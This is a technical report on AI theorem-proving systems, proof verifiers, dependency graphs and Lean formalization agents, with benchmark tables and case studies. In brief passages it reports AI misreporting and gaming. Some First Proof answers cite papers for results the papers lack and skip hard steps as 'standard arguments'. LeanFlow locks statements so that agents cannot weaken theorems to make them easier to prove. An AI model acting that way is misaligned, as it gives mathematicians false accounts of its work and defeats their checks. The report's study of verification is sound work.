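A real theorem may still not fit the proof that needs it. *Re²Math* (2026), a benchmark in which models look for a published theorem to fill a gap in a proof, treats whether the source supports the theorem and whether the theorem fills the gap as separate questions. A model has to preserve the theorem's hypotheses, the objects it covers, its quantifiers and the strength of its conclusion, and must decline to answer if the paper contains nothing suitable. One check covers only whether the source supports the restated theorem, so a statement can pass it and still fail to fill the gap. Access to the exact wording was decisive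 in one of the AI co-mathematician's test problems, in representation theory. The system retrieved precise theorems from papers and applied them correctly, while models without literature access tried more general theorems and couldn't match the conditions to the problem.

Formal libraries have search tools too. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists LeanSearch and four others for Mathlib. If an agent retrieves Fermat's theorem from a formal library, it can't apply the theorem to a prime in Lean without a proof that the prime leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. In a prose proof, the agent and the verifier have to notice this condition themselves.

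## How often are wrong claims accepted, and does the structure help?

A long proof relies on every stored claim it uses, so even a low error rate per claim can add up. Suppose a theorem needs n accepted claims, each is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent. All n claims are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The last row of the table uses n = 664, the number of facts behind Danus's matroid theorem.

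| Claims needed | Chance of an error if p = 1% | Chance of an error if p = 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 664 | 99.9% | 49% |

Even if only one accepted claim in a thousand is wrong, a proof of that size has about a 50% chance of containing an error. Liu and colleagues call the precision of Danus's verifier "the load-bearing assumption of the architecture".

Real errors aren't independent. If the workers and the verifier run on the same model, the misconception that produced a wrong step can also keep the verifier from noticing it, and one misread source can introduce errors into every claim that cites it. Jiang and colleagues note that starting a fresh verifier for each claim separates the conversations but doesn't make the errors statistically independent. When errors cluster, the formula overstates the chance that any one proof contains an error. In the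 extreme case where 100 claims are either all right or all wrong, that chance is 1%, not the 63% the formula gives. But clustering makes a second check less useful. Two independent verifiers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%, while two that miss the same errors would still miss 10%.

A wrong claim in a proof also doesn't always invalidate the theorem. Suppose a proof cites the lemma that every odd number above 1 is prime, but uses it only for 3, 5 and 7. The lemma is false, since 9 = 3 × 3, but replacing it with a statement about those three numbers repairs the proof. In other cases the claim is true and only its proof is flawed, as with Lemma 8.7 in the matroid paper.

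The share of accepted claims that are wrong, p, depends both on the verifier's miss rate, which is the share of wrong submissions it accepts, and on how many submissions are wrong. Suppose a verifier misses 10% of wrong submissions and accepts all the right ones. If 500 of 1,000 submissions are wrong, it accepts 500 right ones and 50 wrong ones, so p is 9%. If only 50 are wrong, it accepts 950 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so p is 0.5%. The same verifier can therefore be good enough for careful workers but far too weak for careless ones. Retries also make it more likely that a wrong claim is accepted. If each reading independently has a one in ten chance of missing a flaw, a worker who submits the same flawed proof ten times gets it accepted with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

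### First Proof and its referees

Measuring either rate requires knowing which proofs are wrong. The best public evidence comes from First Proof, which uses research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published.

The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal trial. *First Proof* (2026) states that the ten questions were not yet a benchmark. Anyone could take part, nobody checked whether the systems had worked without human help, and mathematicians discussed the answers online instead of formally grading them. For some problems, OpenAI submitted the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment.

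Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues turned the second batch into a formal test, which they describe in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). Each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, the problems' authors gave them to several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none. The organizers then ran four systems themselves, giving each one 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help.

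Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Each answer had two or three referees and received one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The top two grades counted as a pass. According to Nature, no earlier test had combined research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

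The third batch, in October, tested five systems under new scoring rules. Referees scored each answer from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct. A missing answer scored 0, so a bad proof could score lower than no answer. Siege, a workflow built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the ten problems.

| Batch | Assessment | Problems solved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| First, February 2026 | Informal expert review | Aletheia 6, OpenAI's internal model about 5 |
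| Second, June 2026 | Referees' grades | ProofCouncil 6, UCLA's system 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro 5, Princeton's Momus 1 |
| Third, October 2026 | Referees' scores | ProofCouncil 9, GPT-6 Astra 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3, Humanize 0 |

The first row comes from Liu. Aletheia is Google DeepMind's research agent. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

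In the second batch, the referees passed 17 of the 39 answers, asked for major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. (ProofCouncil lost one answer to a technical fault.) These results show how often a finished-looking proof fails. The systems didn't necessarily accept all 22 of the failed proofs, though, because they had to submit an answer to every problem, whether or not they judged it correct.

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the failed answers often worked through routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with only an appeal to "standard arguments". Some answers cited papers for results the papers did not contain, although the systems had tried to check their citations. A verifier that checks every line equally closely is poorly suited to proofs like these.

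In the individual recommendations that Jiang and colleagues reproduce, the referees disagreed about whether to pass an answer in only one of 39 cases. Their judgments weren't completely independent, because they could ask each other for clarification, but their reports are still good material for testing verifiers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses them to build a grading benchmark. It leaves out one system whose proofs had many errors, along with every answer on which the referees disagreed, so the benchmark covers only the clearer cases.

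### How many errors get through?

OSVerify, the error-finding agent from the start of this report, splits the verifier's job between two agents (*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, 2026). A proposer searches the whole solution for possible errors, and a validator decides separately whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Checking one named error should be easier than judging a whole proof. For example, if the proposer suggests that dividing x² = x by x loses a case, the validator only has to try x = 0.

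A verifier that rejects everything catches every error, so OSVerify's developers measure the share of invalid solutions it rejects while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. Liu gives these results for gpt-oss-120b, a deliberately weak model, on three sets of graded solutions:

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | First Proof problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One verdict from the model | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
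| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means that the method could stay within the 5% limit only by passing every solution. The First Proof set contains 59 invalid solutions and 35 valid ones, so the limit allowed only one valid solution to be rejected. Under that limit, the best method passed about 22 of the invalid solutions. A stronger model would probably miss fewer errors, but these figures are a reason to be wary of relying on a single verdict.

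With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors in research papers that other AI reviewers missed. Experts confirmed a nontrivial mistake in each of the eleven OpenAI preprints mentioned earlier. OpenAI had missed these mistakes in its internal review, but Liu reports that the main conclusions of all eleven still held after revision. These preprints present claimed progress on central problems and are not a random sample of the 722, so the error rate may not apply to the rest.

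**Danus.** Liu and colleagues report "essentially no false positives" on the problems they tested, meaning that the verifier almost never accepted a flawed proof. They had to withdraw facts in only one of six projects, the one with the wrong definition of "nilpotent". This is encouraging, but the experts were reading finished manuscripts, which use only some of the accepted facts. In the "nilpotent" project, the main theorem depends on about ten of the 687 surviving facts, so errors among the others could easily have gone unnoticed. In November, Liu, who helped develop Danus, listed "occasional verifier false positives" among its limitations and gave them as a reason for building OSVerify.

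**Ansatz.** Jiang and colleagues removed the separate verifier and had workers check their own proofs using its instructions. The workers rejected only 3 of their 831 submissions. A fresh verifier later reread 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20 of them, or 9.7%. It rejected 5 of the 81 claims named as targets in the runs and 15 of the 125 others. If a tenth of accepted claims were wrong, a proof that used ten of them would contain an error about 65% of the time, by the formula above.

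The 206 claims were not a random sample. They included every available claim for four problems. For the other six, the team chose the named targets and 12 more claims at fixed intervals. The fresh verifier may also have wrongly rejected some claims. The team did not run the same re-review on claims that a separate verifier had originally accepted, so one can't tell how much of the 9.7% comes from self-review and how much from chance differences between two readings of the same proof.

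The Ansatz team ran the system on twelve open problems and reports five full solutions and seven partial ones. Five of the twelve results, including four of the full solutions, have Lean formalizations, which are a firmer check than the system's own model verifier. The other seven rest mainly on that verifier.

For EULER, Ren counted errors in final conclusions instead of lemmas. The 120 test conjectures came from papers by active combinatorialists. The test set excluded famous problems because a model may have seen discussions of them in training. EULER produced 10 proofs, 3 refutations, 45 partial or conditional results and 3 incorrect conclusions, and left 59 conjectures unresolved. Of the 16 conjectures it appeared to settle, it was wrong on 3, or 19%. Human reviewers caught all three errors, and none entered the claim graph as verified.

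Before starting a compute-intensive search, EULER runs six *stress tests* that need little compute on its translation of the conjecture. They check, for example, that the implication runs in the right direction and that the translation handles the smallest cases. With only generic checks, the system settled 12 conjectures correctly and reached 9 incorrect conclusions. With the stress tests, it settled 13 correctly and reached 3 incorrect conclusions.

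The fall from 9 to 3 is large, but it rests on few cases. Both versions were wrong on two conjectures, and only one version was wrong on eight others. In seven of those eight, it was the version without stress tests. If the tests made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.070).

Stricter rules also reject good results. Ren took 26 candidates whose proofs or counterexamples were valid for the translated problem, and applied four rules for deciding whether they settled the original conjecture:

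| Rule | Correct and accepted | Incorrect but accepted | Withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept every valid translated result | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Generic tests | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| Stress tests for the particular translation | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Strict certification | 12 | 0 | 14 |

Strict certification removed all ten errors but also removed four correct results. That makes it worth doing before announcing that a conjecture is settled, but less so for a promising lead that people will check anyway. Ren therefore uses the stress tests by default and keeps strict certification for high-risk results.

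Mixing models also seems to help, though mostly to settle more conjectures. With about the same amount of compute, EULER settled an average of 11.1 conjectures when it used several copies of one model and 12.8 when it used a mixture. Its incorrect conclusions fell from an average of 3.7 to 3.0, but that difference is too small to rely on over 120 conjectures.

EULER's overall advantage is also uncertain. The full system settled 13 conjectures, while a version that searched only for translations into distant fields settled 8. The gain is 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 8.4, which includes zero.

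### Does the graph itself help?

Using their own criterion, Jiang and colleagues report ten passes for Ansatz on First Proof's second batch, seven for Danus, six for the coding agent Codex and four for a plain model run. For nine of Ansatz's passes, its model verifier accepted a proof of the full problem. The tenth is a partial result on a probability problem called Bernoulli.

Ansatz's ten can't be compared with ProofCouncil's six, because no referees graded Ansatz's proofs. Expert review would be especially valuable for three of the nine full solutions, because the official referees passed no system on those problems. Ansatz also had more time, and it ran in September, three months after the organizers published the solutions. The team switched off web search so that the agents couldn't look up the answers, but the model may have seen them in training. Such leaks can affect results. When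 Ren restored 23 items that EULER's screening had removed because they contained clues to a solution, the system settled 2.1 more conjectures on average.

Jiang and colleagues then removed one part of Ansatz at a time. Every version solved the same five problems, so the table shows only the other five. It lists the full system's first-session and final results separately because the team gave the full system extra time on the two problems it had not solved in the first session.

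| Version | SPDE | Tree lattice | Von Neumann | Dilation | Bernoulli | Total of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Full system, first session | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 8 |
| Full system, with extra time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 10 |
| Flat notebook instead of fact graph | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 8 |
| No exploration graph or curator | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 7 |
| Self-review | Failed re-review | Yes | No | No | No | 6 |
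| No strategy advice | Yes | No | No | No | No | 6 |

Of the reduced versions, only the flat notebook version removes the fact graph. Its workers wrote their facts one after another in a notebook without dependency links, and a separate verifier still checked them. It solved eight problems and the full system solved ten, but the full system had ten workers and the reduced versions had five. Jiang and colleagues say that the comparison is not a matched control. In its first session, the full system solved the same eight problems as the notebook version. The comparison therefore gives no good reason to think that the graph helped solve these problems.

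The reduced versions do have matching set-ups, and the one without the fact graph did best. This suggests that the fact graph mattered less than the other parts that were removed, although a difference of one or two problems could easily be luck. These problems are also a poor test of a fact graph, because each has a human proof of at most eight pages, and an agent can keep an argument of that length in a notebook. ProofCouncil had the best official result in both refereed batches, and Gong and colleagues note that its critic evaluates the manuscript as a whole. Any benefit from a graph is more likely to appear in proofs that depend on hundreds of claims.

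A large graph does not indicate success either. Bernoulli accounts for 4,102 of Ansatz's 5,013 accepted facts and about a third of its tokens, but it is the one problem Ansatz only partly solved. Dilation took 586 facts.

On the third batch, Ansatz used GPT-6 Astra and recorded nine full solutions, again as judged by its own verifier. GPT-6 Astra had scored seven in the official test. The extra two may come from the graph, the additional workers, the longer time limit or the more lenient judge. Referees had passed GPT-6 Astra's solution to the one problem that Ansatz failed to solve.

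The comparison between Danus and its predecessor Rethlas has a similar difficulty. On the matroid problem, both used the same models for their workers and verifier and started from the same prompt. Rethlas failed three times and Danus succeeded in its one run. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how Danus organizes the work. That may be right, but Danus also had seven parallel workers, a planning agent, advice from GPT-5.5-pro and about five days. The result supports the system as a whole but doesn't show whether the graph itself helped.

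Albilich's experiments kept its proof graph and changed other parts of the system. Gong and colleagues compared runs with and without computer algebra on Problem 17.91 in the Kourovka Notebook. The run with computer algebra used 32% fewer tokens, but neither run solved the problem. The PhD advisor seemed to help on Problem 21.142, where the run without it failed and used 85% more tokens. On Problem 20.2, runs with and without the advisor found the same answer using similar resources. Each version was run only once per problem, so these results are closer to case studies than to measurements.

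Albilich also marked all ten of its test questions from the RealMath benchmark as solved. People found that nine of its answers matched the reference answers, but could not establish whether the tenth, a formula, was equivalent to the reference answer.

The restart test described earlier, from Ren's evaluation of EULER, comes closest to isolating the effect of a claim graph, because it compared a task graph alone with a task graph and claim graph together. It is good evidence that a claim graph helps a system keep its records consistent after a change, but it doesn't show that the claims were right. To test that, someone would have to run the same models with the same budget, with and without a graph, and have experts check a random sample of the claims each version accepted.

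## How is a written proof turned into a graph and then into Lean?

In systems such as Danus, agents declare the premises of each claim as they work. Most proofs start as prose, with no such record. Before anyone can formalize such a proof piece by piece, a person or program has to find its claims and work out which depend on which, a task people did by hand for years.

### Blueprints

A *blueprint* is a human-readable plan of a formal proof. Patrick Massot wrote the tool leanblueprint in 2020 for a project on sphere eversion, the theorem that one can smoothly turn a sphere inside out if its surface may pass through itself. The tool works on LaTeX, the typesetting language in which mathematicians write papers. Its documentation, *Lean blueprints*, describes three main commands:

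- `\lean` gives the name of the matching definition or theorem in the Lean code.
- `\uses` lists the statements on which the surrounding text depends.
- `\leanok` marks the surrounding text as fully formalized.

Here is how L3, from the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, might look in a blueprint:

```
\begin{lemma}
  \label{lem:both-even}
  \lean{both_even}
  \leanok
  If $p$ and $q$ are integers and $p^2 = 2q^2$,
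  then $p$ and $q$ are both even.
\end{lemma}
\begin{proof}
  \uses{lem:evenness}
  Apply the evenness lemma to $p$, and then to $q$.
\end{proof}
```

The statement has a `\leanok` mark and the proof doesn't, so someone has stated L3 in Lean but hasn't proved it there yet. Lean allows this through `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean gives a warning but lets later proofs use the theorem.

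Statements and proofs also have separate `\uses` commands. L3 needs the evenness lemma only for its proof. If L3's statement relied on a special definition, that definition would go in a `\uses` command inside the lemma. This separation affects the order of work, because people can state a theorem in Lean only after the definitions it uses exist, but they can then use the theorem elsewhere long before its proof is ready.

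The leanblueprint tool draws a graph from these commands and colours each node by its progress. The colours show, for example, which statements are ready to formalize, which have a proof, and which have a proof along with everything they depend on.

PrimeNumberTheoremAnd is a project to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out among large numbers, along with related results. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) describes it as large and community-driven. For one version of the theorem, *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) counts 309 theorems and definitions in the project's own code. A volunteer can replace a theorem's `sorry` with a proof while someone else proves another theorem that uses it, because the second proof relies only on the first theorem's statement.

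Volunteers also don't need to understand the whole argument. The blueprint for another project, on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) conjecture in combinatorics, has 218 statements and 403 dependencies, so each statement depends directly on about two others on average. Ma notes that dividing a proof this way lets people who aren't expert mathematicians contribute.

The weakness of leanblueprint is that people type the dependencies and the `\leanok` marks by hand. Its `checkdecls` command confirms only that each Lean name in the blueprint exists. It would not detect a `\leanok` mark on a proof that still contains `sorry`, or a new Lean proof that no longer uses the lemmas listed in the blueprint.

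### Drawing the graph from the Lean code

LeanArchitect, the package that Zhu and colleagues built, removes this mismatch by treating the Lean code as the authority. Contributors tag a theorem in the code and write its prose statement beside it:

```
@[blueprint "lem:both-even"
  (statement := /-- If $p^2 = 2q^2$, then $p$ and $q$
  are both even. -/)]
theorem both_even (p q : Int) (h : p^2 = 2 * q^2) :
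    Even p ∧ Even q := by
  sorry_using [evenness]
```

LeanArchitect then finds the dependencies by looking through everything the statement and proof use, directly or indirectly. It checks for `sorry` to see whether the proof is complete. From this it writes the `\lean`, `\uses` and `\leanok` commands, and leanblueprint draws the graph as before. An unfinished proof has no dependencies to find, so the last line of the example declares the lemma the author expects to need. Once someone writes the real proof, LeanArchitect reads the dependencies from that instead.

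When Zhu and colleagues converted five existing projects, they found several errors in the handmade blueprints. The Carleson project, on the convergence of Fourier series, listed a theorem that its proof never used, because the Lean code used a related one instead. In a project on Brownian motion, a missing edge made a lemma look unused. Other blueprints did not mark results that were already in Mathlib. Zhu and colleagues give examples but no error rate.

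An accurate graph can also expose a wrong statement. In PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, Terence Tao noticed that an AI-generated proof of a lemma about an Erdős problem didn't depend on any of the lemmas around it. The proof was valid, but the lemma was misstated. A handmade graph might have hidden the problem by showing the edges the planners expected.

LeanArchitect doesn't compare the prose with the code, so the prose can still describe a different proof from the one in the Lean file. People must also maintain by hand any part of the blueprint that has no Lean code yet.

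### ProofFlow: one lemma for each step

A blueprint needs someone to divide up the proof. Cabral, Do and colleagues (2025), in *ProofFlow*, give this job to a language model. Their system, which they developed at Huawei, works in three stages:

1. The *graph builder* splits the theorem and its proof into conditions, definitions, lemmas and conclusions. For each one it lists the dependencies and writes a version that makes sense on its own. A program checks that the graph has no cycles or references to later steps, and that every node except a conclusion supports another. If a check fails, the model tries again.
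2. The *formalizer* translates each node into Lean, with `sorry` in place of a proof.
3. The *tactic completer* replaces each `sorry` with a proof.

When the tactic completer works on a lemma, it receives only the earlier steps that the graph lists for that lemma. For L3, it would get L1 but not L2. Without this limit, a model often takes a shortcut. In one benchmark problem, the written proof derived its third step from the second, but the model derived it from the first and left the second unused. The Lean proof was valid, but it no longer tested the author's reasoning. The limit prevents a proof from using unlisted steps, but the proof can still leave out listed ones.

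If the tactic completer fails, ProofFlow tries to prove the negation of the lemma. Suppose a step claims that every even number is a multiple of 4. The model won't find a proof, but it can prove the negation using the number 2 as a counterexample, so ProofFlow reports a problem in the written step. If the model can prove neither the lemma nor its negation, ProofFlow attributes the failure to the prover.

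Cabral and colleagues tested the system on 184 undergraduate theorems with written proofs, which had an average of 8.4 nodes each. They score a proof with n steps by the formula

ProofScore = (1/n) × Σ fᵢ cᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is a model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the Lean version of step i matches the prose. The value of cᵢ is 1 if the Lean code for the step compiles with its proof and 0 if it doesn't. The value of dᵢ is 1 if the step has the right dependencies and 0 otherwise. A four-step proof in which three steps are perfect and the fourth lacks its Lean proof would score 0.75.

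The table gives the results with reasoning models and up to five tries at each stage.

| Method | ProofScore | Steps with a working proof | Complete proofs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProofFlow | 0.545 | 74.2% | 37.5% |
| ProofFlow without the limit on earlier steps | 0.417 | 68.1% | 35.3% |
| Translating the whole proof at once | 0.123 | not applicable | 14.1% |
| Translating one step after another, without a graph | 0.072 | 10.5% | 0.5% |

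The gap between 0.545 and 0.123 exaggerates ProofFlow's advantage over whole-proof translation, because ProofFlow gets credit for each successful step, while a whole-proof translation with a single error scores 0. The share of complete proofs is a fairer comparison, and ProofFlow still leads by 37.5% to 14.1%. However, part of that difference may come from the models, because ProofFlow used models trained specifically for Lean and the whole-proof method used a general one.

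Comparing the two versions of ProofFlow isolates the effect of the limit, which raised the score from 0.417 to 0.545 but the share of complete proofs by only about two percentage points. Much of the gain in score therefore comes from following the graph. This part is guaranteed, because Cabral and colleagues set dᵢ to 1 for every step when the limit is on. If the graph builder got the proof's structure wrong, the score would not reflect it. The benchmark includes graphs that people have checked, which could be used to measure how often the graph builder is right, but these results don't include that measurement.

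Most failures came from translation. In the best version, the formalizer caused 38.9% of steps to fail, usually by producing a Lean statement that did not match the prose. Another 5.6% failed at the proof stage, and 2.2% failed because of a problem in the written step.

### Finding dependencies in existing papers

KnowTeX (Uskuplu, Moss and de Paiva, 2026) uses fixed rules to extract a graph from an ordinary LaTeX file, without Lean or a language model. If the proof of a theorem contains a cross-reference to a lemma, KnowTeX adds an edge from the lemma to the theorem. If a definition introduces a term in italics and a later statement uses that term, it adds an edge between the two. Some rules are guesses, such as linking a corollary that has no references to the nearest theorem above it. The author can then review and correct the edges.

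Uskuplu and colleagues compared KnowTeX's graphs with handmade graphs for three texts. The lead author made the first two handmade graphs, and contributors to the PFR project made the third. For the PFR test, KnowTeX worked on a copy of the project's blueprint without its `\uses` commands.

| Text | Edges in the handmade graph | Found | Missed | Extra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Notes on group theory | 64 | 54 | 10 | 14 |
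| Chapters of a category theory textbook | 61 | 46 | 15 | 19 |
| PFR blueprint | 403 | 308 | 95 | 35 |

Extra edges are often harmless. In the group theory notes, 12 of the 14 extra edges are shortcuts, like an edge from L1 straight to the root when the graph already connects them through L3. A missed edge is more serious for a claim graph, because when a claim is withdrawn, the withdrawal can't spread along that edge to the claim that depends on it. KnowTeX missed 24% of the edges in the PFR blueprint, mostly because the text expressed them through notation or ordinary wording instead of cross-references.

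Matching terms can also cause errors. On a glossary of 611 definitions, KnowTeX reduced words to their stems, so it treated the technical term "functional" as the same word as "function" and produced 77 false edges. The glossary's own links were also incomplete. Uskuplu and colleagues judged that 254 of the 433 edges KnowTeX added to them were real dependencies.

In *TheoremGraph*, Kurgan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this at a much larger scale. They extracted 11.7 million statements from mathematics preprints and proposed 18.3 million dependencies between them. Each dependency is an edge labeled with the kind of evidence behind it. To estimate the error rate, they had a separate language model judge the edges within 500 papers.

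| Evidence for the edge | Edges proposed | Share the judge accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| An explicit reference | 5,051 | 98.8% |
| A nearby reference or a phrase such as "Theorem 3.2" | 4,616 | 76.6% |
| Shared notation | 6,241 | 42.7% |

The weaker methods make predictable mistakes, such as linking neighbouring theorems that are parallel results or two statements that both call a region Ω. The judge also found 6,372 dependencies that all three methods had missed, often because the author used an earlier result without mentioning it. Together the three methods found about 61% of the dependencies that the judge recognized, and explicit references alone found about 31%. These figures are estimates because the judge is a model.

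One result can explicitly cite another without depending on it. In one of the papers, Theorem 3 from the introduction is restated later as Proposition 48, with a reference back to it. The two are the same statement, so neither is a premise of the other, and the judge rejected the edge between them.

Similar statements need even more care. TheoremGraph compares short descriptions of Lean theorems with descriptions of statements in papers, and another model judges whether the closest pairs match. The model accepted 47,952 of about 100,800 pairs, including some in which one statement is only a special case of the other. A mathematician graded ten pairs and agreed with the model on eight.

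An earlier check included a misleading match between two definitions of a covering number, the number of balls of a given size needed to cover a set. The paper allowed the centres of the balls to lie anywhere, but the Lean definition required them to lie in the set. For example, if the set is the two endpoints of an interval and each ball's radius is half the interval's length, the covering number is one under the paper's definition and two under the Lean definition.

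An edge in the graphs that Park defines marks only an actual use, where a proof relies on a result as a premise. Finding an edge is separate from checking the step, because a proof can rely on a result and still misapply it. For example, a proof that applies L1 to √2 depends on L1, but the step is invalid because √2 isn't an integer.

### Following an error through a manuscript

The Ansätze platform combines the two jobs when a user uploads a manuscript. According to Jiang and colleagues, it first divides the text into statements and proofs and records where each one appears. A fresh model then reviews each result, but if the platform can't interpret its answer, the result doesn't count as reviewed. Errors and gaps pass only along dependencies that come from the text, not along those a model infers.

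In the test manuscript about odd numbers, the error also reaches a corollary that no model has reviewed, so a reader who opens only the corollary still gets a warning.

The figures from TheoremGraph support leaving out the inferred links. If warnings about errors spread along links inferred from shared notation, more than half of those links could cast doubt on unrelated results. But explicit references covered less than a third of the dependencies in those papers. If the manuscripts on Ansätze are similar, many results that depend on a faulty lemma will get no warning, so the absence of a warning isn't evidence that a theorem is safe.

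The odd-number example does not measure how accurately Ansätze finds dependencies, and the estimates from TheoremGraph may not carry over to it.

### Agents that fill in the proofs

A graph taken from prose leaves out most of what Lean needs. Kurgan and colleagues found about 1.6 dependencies per statement in papers, compared with about 29 per declaration in Lean projects. The Lean figure includes definitions and small facts that no author would mention. To formalize a paper, someone has to supply these and the steps missing from its proofs.

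Zhu and colleagues divided this work between two AI systems. GPT-5 Pro wrote a proof of Taylor's theorem in several variables and turned it into a Lean blueprint with `sorry` placeholders, which Aristotle then tried to replace with proofs. After some revisions of the blueprint, the graph had narrowed the problem to three unproved nodes, but the models did not find the cause. Several lemmas used Lean's ordinary derivative for functions on an interval, which causes trouble at the endpoints, where the function may have no suitable values on one side. A person switched to a derivative that uses only values within the interval and proved the remaining lemmas.

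*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs Rethlas, which writes proofs in prose, with Archon, which turns them into Lean. Archon first divides the proof into files and writes the main statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs. A Lean agent then fills in the proofs. When it gets stuck, a planning agent reads its report and gives it a new task. Finally, Archon checks that the project compiles and contains no placeholders or unapproved axioms.

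The planning agent starts each time with a fresh context. Ju and colleagues found that after many failed attempts, the Lean agent became more likely to stop working on a hard lemma, partly because its context still contained its own pessimistic notes. For larger projects, they added a third agent that reviews several sessions at once, since repeated dead ends are hard to see within one session. *Fyan* (2026), a paper on another formalization system, lists the current version of Archon as using blueprints in the form of dependency graphs.

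The main example from Ju and colleagues is a 2014 algebra question about whether one property of a ring (a system whose elements can be added and multiplied) implies a stronger one. Rethlas found a counterexample in about 45 minutes. Archon then formalized the proof in about 80 hours, producing 19,448 lines of Lean. It also had to formalize key results from six other papers, because the prose proof only cited them. These results are therefore part of the dependency graph, with their own proofs, unlike the papers that Danus cites. People helped only by downloading papers behind paywalls. Ju and colleagues estimate that an experienced person formalizes 150 to 250 lines a day, so the same amount of code would take that person roughly 80 to 130 working days.

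Hints from a mathematician can speed up formalization. With three proofs unfinished, Ju and colleagues copied the project and added a written outline of a possible approach to one copy. Archon finished in 2 hours and 12 minutes with the outline and 3 hours and 43 minutes without it. It didn't follow the suggested approach but used some of the outline's intermediate observations. This is a single comparison within a case study. Archon also formalized solutions to two First Proof problems, one with a one-sentence hint, but the team chose those problems partly because Mathlib covered the necessary background.

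*LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software to control more of the process. It builds a blueprint that links each passage of a paper to a Lean declaration, its dependencies and notes on its proof. Before any proving starts, a separate model compares each Lean statement with the source and sends it back if they differ. LeanFlow then locks the statements so that an agent can't make a theorem easier to prove by weakening it.

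A program keeps the declarations in a queue and gives the agent one at a time. The agent may add helper lemmas, and it moves on only after Lean accepts its proof. LeanFlow also saves failed attempts outside the conversation, because agents otherwise tend to repeat them after the system shortens a long history.

To test the queue, Milikić and colleagues formalized two short papers with and without it, and allowed up to 2,000 calls to the model.

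| Model | With the queue and search tools | Without the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | Finished both papers, in 1,043 and 1,278 calls | Failed on both |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished both papers | Finished both papers, but read more text |

The weaker model succeeded only with the queue, while the stronger one succeeded either way and the queue only reduced the cost. The test covered only two papers, but it suggests that stronger models may depend less on this kind of structure.

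Neither project measures how accurately the agents divide up a paper. A mistake in the plan matters less here than in Ansätze, because Lean rejects any finished proof that lacks a premise it needs. A bad plan can still waste a lot of time, and it can leave out part of the paper without Lean detecting the omission.

Other systems aim to formalize complete papers. *Paper2Lean* (2026) focuses on keeping definitions and theorems consistent across a whole paper, which is harder than proving each theorem separately. For example, if page 2 counts 0 as a natural number, a lemma on page 40 has to do the same. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes Theo, a group of agents that formalized the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Written proofs often skip steps, so Theo has to reconstruct each missing step or report it as a gap. It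 found a gap in one of the published STOC proofs, and a computer check confirmed it.

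## What must be recorded before "checked in Lean" can be trusted?

A team that finishes a formalization usually announces that Lean has checked the proof. This may mean only that an editor showed a check mark on the computer that generated the code, or it may mean that outsiders rebuilt the whole project from source and ran the result through several independent checkers. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know what Lean does with a file and what each check assumes.

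### From a Lean file to the kernel

People and AI models usually write Lean proofs with *tactics*, commands that build parts of a proof automatically. The *elaborator*, the part of Lean that reads a file, runs the tactics and fills in whatever the author left out. The result is a *proof term*, a single expression that contains the whole proof. Lean's kernel then checks the term by fixed rules and accepts it only if it proves the stated theorem.

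The course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* trace a small example:

```
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide
```

The tactic `decide` proves statements that a program can settle by calculation. When it is used to prove 2 + 2 = 4, the elaborator produces the term `of_decide_eq_true (id (Eq.refl true))`. The core of this term, `Eq.refl true`, proves only that true equals true, so the kernel has to evaluate the statement 2 + 2 = 4 and get "true" before it can accept the proof. A short term can therefore require a long calculation. Another tactic, `simp`, produces long terms that spell out each simplification, so the length of a term is a poor guide to how long the kernel takes to check it.

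A bug in a tactic does little harm, because the kernel should reject a faulty term wherever it came from. Trusting the kernel means trusting both its logic and the program that implements it. Lean's logic is a form of type theory, in which every object has a type and an ill-formed combination is a syntax error. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result by B. Werner that a version of this logic and ordinary set theory can each be translated into the other, if set theory also has axioms for certain very large sets. The program is the weaker point, and people found serious bugs in it in 2026.

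### What an auditor needs

When the kernel accepts a theorem, Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark beside it. The mark covers that theorem's own proof and takes earlier theorems as given, as this example shows:

```
theorem double (n : Nat) : n + n = n := sorry

theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 1 := double 1

#print axioms one_plus_one
```

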